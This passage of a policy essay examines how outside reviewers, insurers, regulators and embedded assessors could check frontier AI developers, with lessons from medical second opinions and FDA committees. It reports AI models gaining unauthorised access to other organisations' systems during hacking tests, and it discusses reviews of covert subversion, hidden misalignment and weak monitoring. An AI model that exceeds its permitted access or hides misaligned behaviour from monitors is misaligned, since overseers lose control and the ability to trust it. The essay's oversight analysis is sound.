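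Weil concedes this and doesn't rely on insurance alone for the worst risks. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones, and public oversight would continue for risks that premiums don't reflect. Developers could also share the cost of a catastrophe caused by any one of them, as American reactor operators do after a nuclear accident. Weil adds that many precautions, such as better containment of models under test, reduce both ordinary and catastrophic risks. That was true of the Hugging Face breach, but it is less true of publishing the weights of a model that could help design a pathogen, where the whole danger is a rare disaster.

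Weil argues that insurers could price such risks despite the lack of data, because they covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a history of losses, and charged more where they were unsure. A developer that was hard to examine would pay more, which would give it a reason to be more open.

Weil thinks an amendment could connect the FRONTIER Act to insurance. As written, though, the bill protects licensed IVOs from claims over any catastrophe involving a model they assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. An IVO that followed the rules can't be guilty of wilful misconduct. There is a decent argument for this protection, since a small nonprofit couldn't risk a billion-dollar lawsuit and might refuse the work. But it leaves an IVO with only its licence and reputation at stake. An insurer with an IVO licence would probably need an exception, or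 the immunity might shield it from claims on its own policies.

### A regulator that the industry pays for

An industry can also set up one body for all of its members. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers. Developers would share frontier models with it up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the body had shown that its tests worked, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.

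Hassabis proposes that industry provide most of the money, which he considers necessary to attract good people and pay for large-scale testing. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) adds that he wants the independent members to hold a majority and some of them to have won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

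FINRA is more independent of the industry than the term "self-regulator" suggests. Its board has more members from outside the industry than from inside, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, approves its rules and can remove its directors for misconduct. Its record is still mixed. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites a former FINRA head of enforcement who said that some large brokerages find fines cheaper than compliance. In the year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as restricted, it labelled none. The consultancy SLCG thought that at least 13 qualified, but it works for lawyers in securities lawsuits, which gives it a reason to look for misconduct.

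An AI equivalent of FINRA would have fewer funders. FINRA collects fees from more than 3,000 firms, so it can offend any one of them without risking much of its budget. If five AI developers paid equal shares, each would provide a fifth of the budget. A law could fix the shares and make them compulsory, but members could leave a voluntary body and stop paying.

Developers would also have influence through their expertise. Hassabis expects the body to develop its first tests in consultation with them and to write its own secret tests later. In Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues' *How to Design a Better AI Regulator* (2026), Elham Tabassi, formerly chief AI adviser at the US standards agency NIST, explains that researchers had more or less settled how to run a trial when the US began to regulate medicines. But an AI regulator would have to invent its measurements and enforce them at the same time.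 A majority of independent directors won't do much to limit developers' influence if developers write the tests.

The US government considered a similar plan. In July, Eastland and Cook's *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* reported that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a proposal for a body that would report to the SEC. A draft executive order circulated within the administration but had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In September, Bessent warned Congress that the large AI companies must not capture their regulator, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

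The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 15 September that it was working with the other two companies on a Standards body modelled on FINRA. Two weeks later the White House settled for a looser arrangement, a one-page accord signed by six companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a turn towards self-policing. Each company promised to have outside auditors examine its internal controls, and to have an independent committee of its own board review the results and make sure the company fixes any problems. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no enforcement mechanism.

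This accord lets each company choose and pay its own auditors, so it is weaker on the four tests than FINRA, the FRONTIER Act or Hassabis's plan. Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August and now chairs Google DeepMind. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that he plans to spend more time on policy and was the best-known technologist behind the voluntary principles launched at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. Those principles aren't meant to shape regulation.

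### Panels that governments appoint

A government can appoint and pay reviewers without any help from the developers. The EU's scientific panel, which can alert the AI Office to dangerous models, has 60 members. The European Commission selects them for renewable two-year terms. The AI Act requires them to be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, forbids them to take instructions, and makes them publicly declare their interests.

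The panel is therefore well protected from developers, but less so from the Commission, which wants Europe to have a thriving AI industry and may at times want better relations with Washington. If the Commission found a member troublesome, it could wait at most two years for their term to end and then choose somebody else. A single term of five or six years would remove that possibility.

Long terms help only if nobody can end them early. The US vaccine advisory committee's recommendations influence which vaccines American insurers must cover. Its 17 members served terms of up to four years that ended at different times, which normally stops a new government from replacing everyone at once. On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17. His department said the administration could not otherwise have appointed a majority of the members until 2028. Two days later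 Kennedy named eight replacements, and in December 2025 the new committee voted to stop recommending that every baby get a hepatitis B vaccine at birth.

Kennedy justified the dismissals by saying the committee was plagued by conflicts of interest. A rule meant to protect reviewers' independence can therefore be used to justify removing them, especially if it is vague. For AI reviewers, a statute could list the financial ties that disqualify a member, require the government to make its case against each member separately, and have someone other than the minister decide. This would make it harder to remove a bad reviewer, but that is a smaller risk than a minister replacing the whole panel, because the other members can outvote one bad reviewer.

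A minister with a strong view on AI could have reason to do the same. The government might want to favour a national champion or punish a company it dislikes, and either motive would affect whom it appoints. Industry funding might then be an advantage, because a levy set in law would keep the reviewers working if the government wanted to cut their budget.

### The shortage of qualified people

All of these arrangements have to recruit from the same small group. Freedman and Hadfield, who favour IVOs, acknowledge in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026) that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies. Among outside organisations, they name METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, along with cybersecurity and audit firms. They expect the FRONTIER Act to create a market that draws more experts out of the companies, which is plausible but would take years.

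Most of these candidates have some tie to the developers. The large audit firms sell consulting to technology companies. METR doesn't charge developers for its evaluations, but it needs them to grant access to their models, and a developer that disliked its findings could invite another evaluator next time. People also move between developers and reviewers. Kahn reports that the Trump administration replaced its first choice to run the government's AI testing centre, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months.

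A ban on everyone with a past tie to a developer might leave too few reviewers. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people could competently review a major release. Sixty work for developers, 25 left one in the past three years (five from each of five companies), and 15 have no recent tie. If each developer needs its own panel of five, a strict ban leaves 15 people to fill 25 seats. If former employees only have to sit out reviews of their old company, all 40 outsiders can serve and each developer has 35 to choose from.

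That is a reasonable compromise, but former employees may still own shares in their old company, which would rise in value if a rival's launch were delayed. They should have to sell those shares before they serve. Conflicts of interest from future jobs are harder to prevent. A reviewer who hopes to join a developer next year has a reason to be agreeable now, but a long ban on such moves would put off good candidates, because developers pay much more than nonprofits or governments do. Reviewers who accept a ban would need salaries that make up some of the difference.

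Some of the shortage of independent reviewers comes from looking only for specialists in AI safety. Virologists and network engineers could each review part of a release, and few of them have worked for an AI developer.

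## What the reviewers are allowed to see and publish

Even independent, well-paid reviewers with secure posts can know only what the developer shows them. If they get only the developer's summary, they can find mistakes in its reasoning, but they will rarely discover a danger that the developer overlooked or left out. They also have more reason to copy the developer's opinion, because they have little other information.

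On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the company noticed a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth case. A reviewer who read only the July announcement could not have known that the count was wrong. Preparing the raw records for an outsider led Anthropic to find the error itself.

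Giving reviewers better evidence can stop more unsafe releases than finding better reviewers. In the earlier example, the developer let 100 unsafe releases through. Suppose 30 went ahead because of faulty reasoning that a careful reader could spot in the safety case, and 70 because the developer had missed or omitted a fact. A reviewer who sees only the safety case but never overlooks faulty reasoning would stop 30. Reviewers who can examine the underlying evidence would stop 60, even if they missed 40% of both kinds of mistake.

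### Three levels of access to a model

In January 2026 two groups of researchers proposed scales for describing how much outsiders can see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) deals with testing a model, and considers how much access evaluators have to the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how much time they have.

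With black-box access, evaluators can send the model prompts and read its answers and sometimes its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. With white-box access, evaluators can see all the internal activity and can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further. Charnock and colleagues define three access levels by combining these types of access with the amount of information the developer provides.

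| Level | What evaluators get | What they can conclude | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, minimal information | Whether basic tests reveal dangers or weak safeguards | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box access, substantial information | More precisely what the model can do and where it is vulnerable | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box access, comprehensive information | Probably the most accurate estimate of the risk | Step changes in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

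Black-box tests are much better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. If a model explains how to make a nerve agent, the evaluators know that it can. If it doesn't, it may lack the knowledge or be refusing, or the evaluators may have prompted it poorly. An evaluator who can fine-tune the model can train it to stop refusing, then repeat the test.

Extra time also helps the developer. Evaluators who can repeat a test may find that an alarming result was a fluke, so fewer safe releases are stopped by mistake. But outside evaluators often get very little time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Britain's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The longest access period in Charnock and colleagues' scheme is more than 20 working days.

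The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, and the three levels are partly an attempt to define it. By their criteria, reviewers who test a model under a referral procedure should usually have AL3, since the release may depend on their findings. Giving them that access safely is difficult because some of the tools that would let outsiders examine a model without exposing its secrets are still too slow or cumbersome for routine use at this scale.

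### Four levels of assurance about a company

Even complete access to a model would not have revealed that OpenAI's automatic shut-off failed in September, or that staff were slow to stop the run. To learn this, reviewers need incident records and conversations with the people involved. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of whole companies. Auditors' access could include staff interviews, records of how the company makes decisions, and figures on its use of computing power.

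At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly reach conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues call this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. They recommend AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors see more private material, depend less on the company's statements and can judge risks across the company.

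AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet. Auditors at AAL-3 would take still less on trust, and at AAL-4 they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Until AAL-4 is feasible, every outside review will depend partly on the developer's honesty, so a referral rule would need a serious penalty for misleading the reviewers.

Some contributors to this proposal work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would probably get more work if developers adopted it. These contributors have also seen how little a developer may show an evaluator. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no auditor could meet the higher standards today.

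They also recommend that auditors list the assumptions behind a conclusion and treat the conclusion as expired when one of them stops being true. For example, reviewers might approve internal deployment on the assumption that a model can't reach the open internet. If an engineer later gives the model a browser, the approval should lapse without anyone having to prove that the browser is dangerous.

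### METR's October review of Anthropic

In October 2026, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report to assess whether Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues for this with eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do harm without anyone noticing). Others are that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from any such misalignment.

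Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and kept all of its conclusions.

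METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

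The reasons matter because they determine how long the conclusion will hold. If the risk is low because the safeguards work, it may stay low when a more capable model arrives, but if it is low because the models can't do much harm, each improvement in the models weakens the case that the risk is low. A regulator who knew only that METR agreed with Anthropic would not know which reason applied.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That was reasonable evidence to use, but reviewers who see a model before its release won't have it.

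In the autumn METR got much deeper access for its separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Over about 11 weeks it examined internal data and interviewed staff. The data included test scores for unreleased models, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration.

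METR agreed every time that the risk was low, and the extra access did not change that overall verdict. But it did change METR's view of the monitoring and of the pace of progress, both of which affect what a developer should do before its next model.

### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would host embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access to internal material. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes his pledge to give them "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both the training process and finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

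By mid-October Anthropic had given six METR researchers employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs called this a real step but said that six people can't audit a frontier lab and would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Six people each reading 100 transcripts a day would need about 42 years to read the flagged ones alone. Reviewers therefore have to sample or use AI, which brings back the problem of shared errors. Krell's objection is a sound warning against treating six people's silence as reassurance. But six people who are free to look anywhere can still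 find a serious problem, and a developer can't easily predict where they will look.

Gyges raises a stronger objection, that Anthropic could take away any power METR has over it. The comparison with bank supervisors fails here because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. This objection applies to all of these arrangements, though a law could fix the problem by giving assessors a right to stay. Gyges also doubts METR's independence because its staff have social ties to the industry.

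Sam Altman responded to Amodei's pledge the same day. KSL describes him as supporting the idea of evaluators with employee-like access, while thezvi treats his response as a promise that OpenAI would do the same.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Depending on the task, their assessors can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved copies of models from different stages of training, and can talk to the staff responsible. This is far more access than most outside evaluators get. However, thezvi reports that the assessors cannot see staff messages on Slack and that OpenAI limits whom they may talk to.

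Apollo has the broadest of the four tasks. Six of its people will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions and whether the company would notice. They will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt.

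METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment and also asked to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is narrower. The two have preliminarily agreed on a broader study of monitoring but haven't settled its scope.

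Transluce, a research organisation, has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of the tests OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment late in training. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. This work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it looks more like technical assistance than review, although Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns.

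None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which was the first task on Amodei's list. Nor will any of them judge a particular decision before it is final, as reviewers would under a referral procedure. The closest thing is a second assessment that OpenAI and Transluce plan for early 2027, which would last about eight weeks and cover how test results influence release decisions.

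OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, which include outside audits of its internal controls. thezvi finds this plausible, which is reasonable if internal controls include monitoring and safety tests. But the accord calls for much less than employee-level access, so OpenAI could satisfy it and still fall short of what Altman said in September.

Nathan Calvin calls METR's task extremely narrow, but considers the collaborations reasonable and would welcome them as a first step. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, recalls hearing outside assessors negotiate for small improvements in access. He thought Altman had already settled the matter in public, and when he asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", nobody had a good answer.

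OpenAI replies that deep access has to be balanced against security and confidentiality, and that it developed the rules with the assessors' input. It also points out that nobody has yet standardised how embedded assessments should work. These are fair reasons for starting with a pilot, but they explain a short assessment with a defined task better than they explain the ban on Slack.

Assessors could miss a lot under that ban. Staff often give advice in a message and never repeat it in a formal report, and the early advice that OpenAI need not stop the test behind the Hugging Face breach is of that kind. An assessor might come across such advice while searching the messages, but would have to know to ask for it if limited to interviews and selected documents.

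### The dismissed researchers

In October, OpenAI dismissed Balesni and two other safety researchers, apparently for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. All three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face breach. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi describes OpenAI as "feeling forced" to dismiss them, and a later post leaves open whether the dismissals were justified.

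OpenAI has a legitimate interest in enforcing confidentiality, since confidentiality agreements would not work if employees could decide for themselves which secrets to pass on. The three researchers argue that the November agreements make it easy for the company to hide whatever it wants. Both points can be right. Even if the dismissals were fair, employees who have seen three colleagues lose their jobs may tell assessors as little as possible.

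A written rule could list what staff may tell assessors without asking a manager, protect anyone who stays within the list, and name a person who can quickly approve requests to share anything else. Staff would then know in advance what they could be fired for, and OpenAI could still punish someone who sent its secrets to a rival.

### Reasons for secrecy

Some limits on access are sensible. An evaluator who studies a model's safeguards learns how to get round them, and a leak of those findings would help attackers. Even grey-box access can expose trade secrets, because outsiders can work out details of a model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to words. Supervising visitors also takes time from staff who may have other safety work to do.

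Charnock and colleagues think developers can handle most of this with methods other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, logs of every file opened, on-site reading rooms and a staff member who coordinates the visit. METR and Redwood Research worked under similar conditions during their pilot at OpenAI last summer. Each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on a device that never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

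These precautions stop files from leaving, but reviewers still remember what they have read. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a researcher who moved between them could reveal a useful idea without meaning to. Separate teams for each developer would reduce the risk but take up more of the few qualified people. Because the danger comes mostly from what reviewers pass on, it is better to let them see nearly everything and restrict what they repeat.

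### Rules on publication

Developers have agreed to quite different publication rules. The table compares four reviews from 2026 and Apollo's ongoing review. The earliest, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covered the use of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Review | The developer's power over the text | What readers learn about the cuts |
|---|---|---|
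| METR at four companies, February–March | Redaction | No important redactions, except where the report notes them |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | Redaction; only a broad summary published | Nothing, since the evaluators could not disclose redactions |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic, October | Redaction or a complete veto | Anthropic made none |
| METR on Anthropic's research speed, November | Redaction of any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made cuts and whether the findings depended on them |
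| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Requests to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How the cuts affect the conclusions |

A veto is the worst of these powers, because readers may never learn that a review existed. If companies veto the harshest reviews, the published ones will make the industry look safer than it is. To its credit, Anthropic allowed a critical review to be published in October, but readers shouldn't have to depend on a company's willingness to do that.

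The summer pilot had a related problem. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got a summary and could not tell whether the company had removed anything, including the most serious finding. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future. Apollo's terms are clearly better.

But a right to disclose redactions doesn't give readers the redacted evidence. Anthropic cut the November assessment heavily, and METR could not describe some of the cuts clearly without revealing what they concealed. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. He defended them in comments quoted by ETV Bharat, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

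That is a good argument against telling the public, but a weak one against telling a regulator. Brundage and colleagues propose that a company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, receive the full report while everyone else gets a summary or a redacted version. In a referral procedure, the regulator should always receive the full report. Requiring a developer to explain to the regulator why it rejected advice is of little use if the regulator can't see the evidence behind that advice.

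Apollo can't publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, Apollo could look for the gap in the logs and publish what it found. Without access to the logs, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing a rumour or a misunderstanding, and staff may speak more freely if their remarks won't appear in public the next day. But asking for confirmation could reveal who talked, especially if only two people knew the monitor had been off. Assessors who can check the records themselves seldom need to ask, so wider access would protect the staff who speak to them.

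## What compulsory review has changed where it has been measured

Good access lets reviewers find mistakes, but somebody still has to act on what they find. Other fields have used outside review for decades, and researchers have measured some of its effects. A review can change a decision, improve it, or make the decision-maker more careful beforehand, and these effects are easy to confuse.

To count changed decisions, researchers need a record of what the decision-maker first intended. To find out whether the changes were improvements, they also have to follow what happened to the patients or the wildlife. The extra care people take when they expect a review (the sentinel effect) doesn't show up in the reviewers' files, so researchers can detect it only by comparison with people who don't expect one. If a reviewer never changes a decision, the review may be useless, or it may have made people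 careful enough beforehand that no changes were needed.

### Caesarean sections in Latin America

The best evidence on compulsory review comes from *Mandatory second opinion to reduce rates of unnecessary caesarean sections* (Althabe, Belizan and colleagues, 2004), a randomised trial in Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Guatemala and Mexico. The researchers paired similar hospitals and randomly chose one in each pair to require a second opinion, while the other carried on as before. Thirty-four hospitals, with 149,276 deliveries, completed the trial. Randomising whole hospitals instead of individual patients allowed the trial to detect the sentinel effect, in which a doctor who has to consult a colleague about one patient may treat the next one differently too.

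The rule required a doctor who decided on a non-emergency caesarean to consult another doctor of equal or higher rank. The second doctor applied written guidelines and discussed the case with the first, who still made the final decision.

Althabe and colleagues had hoped to cut the caesarean rate by 25%. It fell by 7.3% relative to the comparison hospitals, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 14.5%, so the true effect could have been close to zero or about twice as large. Caesareans during labour fell by 12.6%, while planned caesareans hardly changed.

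London's *Hospitals with Second Opinion Policy Perform Fewer Cesarean Sections* reports that doctors obtained a second opinion for 88% of the operations that required one. The second doctor agreed with the plan to operate 96% of the time, and the first doctor dropped the plan in only 2% of cases. The first doctor therefore followed advice against operating about half the time, despite being free to ignore it.

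But a 2% change in decisions is too small to account for a 7.3% fall in operations. Before the rule, the hospitals that introduced it performed about 260 caesareans per 1,000 births. Changing 2% of those decisions would prevent about five operations per 1,000 births. The actual reduction was about 19, according to *Maternity service organisational interventions that aim to reduce caesarean section*, a later review of the evidence. The other 14 or so may be operations that doctors never proposed because they expected to have to justify them.

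That is a plausible sign of the sentinel effect, but there are other explanations. The doctors may have learned from the guidelines, which were introduced alongside the second opinions. The hospitals with the rule also started with a higher rate of caesareans during labour (17% against 15%), so some of the fall might have happened anyway. The confidence interval starts at 0.2%, so the changed decisions could also account for the whole effect.

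The trial found no measurable difference in deaths or intensive care for mothers or babies. Avoiding unnecessary surgery without apparent harm is an improvement, although a trial of this size could miss a small increase in an outcome as rare as maternal death. Contemporary OB/GYN reports that some experts doubted whether the reduction, which it gives as 22 operations per 1,000 deliveries, justified the rule. But the rule required only modest extra work. Even if every caesarean had needed a consultation, the hospitals would have held only about 11 for each operation avoided, and the second doctor was often in the same building.

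A review of a frontier model costs far more than a talk with a colleague, so it would be harder to justify for routine updates if its effect were this small. But the second doctors probably shared much of the first doctors' training and habits, which may be one reason they agreed so often. Reviewers from outside an AI developer might disagree with it more often.

### Second opinions before surgery in the United States

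In the 1970s, American health insurers and unions began arranging second opinions before non-urgent surgery, and some made them compulsory. They wanted to improve care and save money. The Senate Special Committee on Aging asked the health secretary, Margaret Heckler, whether Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, could require second opinions too.

Whether the programmes saved money is disputed because the obvious measure, which counts every operation advised against as a saving, is misleading. In an invented example, 1,000 patients each get a second opinion costing $200, and the second surgeon advises against 150 of the operations. If an operation costs $10,000, the programme appears to save $1.5 million for $200,000 spent on reviews, or $1.3 million net. But if 60 of the 150 patients have the operation within two years anyway, and the other 90 need different treatment costing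 $4,000 each, the net saving is $340,000.

The obvious calculation can also miss savings. If surgeons stop recommending doubtful operations because they expect a check, those patients never enter the programme and nobody counts them. Disagreement between surgeons also doesn't show who was right, so a programme could save money because patients skipped operations they needed.

Lindsey and Newhouse (1990) reviewed the research and found that every study had at least one serious weakness. Some lacked a proper comparison group. Others left out part of the costs or the patients' results, or were too small or too short to detect changes in a general population. Lindsey and Newhouse concluded that the value of the programmes "remains an open question".

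Worner, Chen and colleagues later dealt with one of these problems in *Second Surgical Opinion Programs* (1997). They checked two years of subsequent insurance claims for patients in a union's health plan whose second surgeon had advised against the operation. This kind of follow-up can catch operations that were only postponed, but it can't measure the sentinel effect, because everyone in the sample had already received a recommendation for surgery.

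The same mistake would be easy to make with AI. If reviewers object to ten releases a year and the developer launches eight of those models unchanged a month later, the review has mostly caused delay. A regulator would need to track each model after the objection.

### The FDA and its advisory committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks a committee of outside experts about a drug before deciding whether to approve it. The members, who include some patient and consumer representatives, usually meet in public and vote. This process is weaker than compulsory review because the FDA usually decides whether to hold a meeting and isn't bound by the vote.

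Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, examined 376 committee meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015. The FDA acted against the committee's advice 22% of the time, and more often when the vote was close. In three-quarters of these disagreements, the agency was stricter than its advisers.

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, found that the FDA followed 262 of 298 advisory committee votes (88%) from 2010 to 2021. But in their data the agency looked more lenient than its advisers. It eventually approved 20 new drugs that a committee had voted against and turned down only five that a committee had supported.

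Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from how long they tracked approvals. Zhang and colleagues looked only one year ahead. In Daval and colleagues' data, the FDA had approved just 8 of 66 drugs one year after its advisers voted against them. By November 2022 it had approved 20 of 60, a count that excludes votes a later committee reversed. Drugs approved after a negative vote typically waited 700 days, compared with 74 days after a positive one. Companies may have produced new evidence in the meantime, so a late approval doesn't necessarily mean the FDA overruled its advisers. However, the agency rarely reconvened the committee to review the new evidence.

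Much of the 88% agreement rate would be expected even if the committees had no influence. They supported 71% of the new drugs, and the FDA eventually approved 78%. If the FDA had ignored the votes and approved the same number of drugs at random, it would still have agreed with the committees 62% of the time. The actual link between votes and approvals was much stronger, since the FDA approved 97% of the drugs with a positive vote and 33% of those with a negative one.

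Even this doesn't show that the votes changed anything. Daval and colleagues point out that the advisers may persuade the FDA, predict what it was going to do anyway, or sit on a committee that the FDA arranged to get the answer it wanted. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to know the agency's private view before each meeting, the equivalent of the first doctor's decision in the caesarean trial. Neither study measured whether patients did better because of the advice.

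The best-known disagreement concerned Biogen's Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm (aducanumab). Ten of the 11 committee members voted against it, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*. The FDA approved it anyway in June 2021, and several members resigned. The agency relied on the drug's ability to clear a protein called amyloid from the brain, while the committee had mainly considered whether the trials showed that patients declined more slowly. Reviewers can lose much of their influence if the decision-maker bases the decision on a different question after they have voted. A referral rule for AI could require the developer to return to the reviewers if it changes its main reason for a release.

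Aaron Kesselheim, one of the members who resigned, co-wrote Daval and colleagues' study. He has an obvious reason to think the committees matter, but the study's counts come from public records that anyone can check.

The FDA has also been asking for advice less often. Craven (2022), in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*, reports that the share of newly approved drugs that went to an advisory committee before approval fell from 59% in 2011 to 6% in 2021. In September 2025 the head of the FDA's drug centre, George Tidmarsh, said of meetings on individual drugs, "I don't think they're needed". He partly retracted this and resigned in November over a separate matter.

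The FDA held seven advisory committee meetings in 2025 and went against three of the votes, according to figures from the bank Jefferies in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. That is 43%, compared with 16% in the previous five years. The increase could be chance, since an unchanged 16% rate would produce three or more disagreements in seven votes about 9% of the time.

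On 30 April 2026, after a gap of nine months, an FDA committee considered two AstraZeneca cancer drugs and voted 6–3 against one and 7–1 for the other (McKenzie, *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*). In July another panel narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides, which fits the health secretary's agenda. Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, describes the evidence for their benefits and safety as thin. If the FDA follows that vote, its rate of agreement with its panels will rise, but the decision may well be bad.

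The committees still exist, and in September the FDA (2026) began a national search for new members. But an agency that can choose when to ask for advice can avoid open disagreement by not asking. The 88% figure covers only votes the FDA chose to hold. An AI developer that invited reviewers only when it expected them to agree could report an even better figure.

### Projects that might harm endangered species

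Under section 7 of the US Endangered Species Act, a federal agency that builds, funds or permits a project must consult government wildlife experts if the project might affect a protected species. These experts come from the Fish and Wildlife Service for most land and freshwater species, and from the National Marine Fisheries Service for most marine species.

An informal consultation is enough if harm is unlikely. Otherwise the wildlife agency has up to 135 days, or longer by agreement, to write a formal opinion. If it finds "jeopardy", meaning the project threatens a species' survival, it proposes alternatives. Ya-Wei Li, a conservation lawyer, testified to the House Natural Resources Committee that these alternatives reduce the harm or partly offset it. In the rare cases where no alternative exists, the project's backers can ask a special committee, nicknamed the God Squad, for an exemption.

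Malcom and Li (2015), in *Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision*, studied how the Fish and Wildlife Service had used this power since 2008. Endangered Species Law and Policy's *Widely divergent views of Section 7 consultation described in PNAS articles* gives their figures. The Service completed 81,461 informal consultations in a median of 13 days and 6,829 formal ones in a median of 62 days, and it found jeopardy twice.

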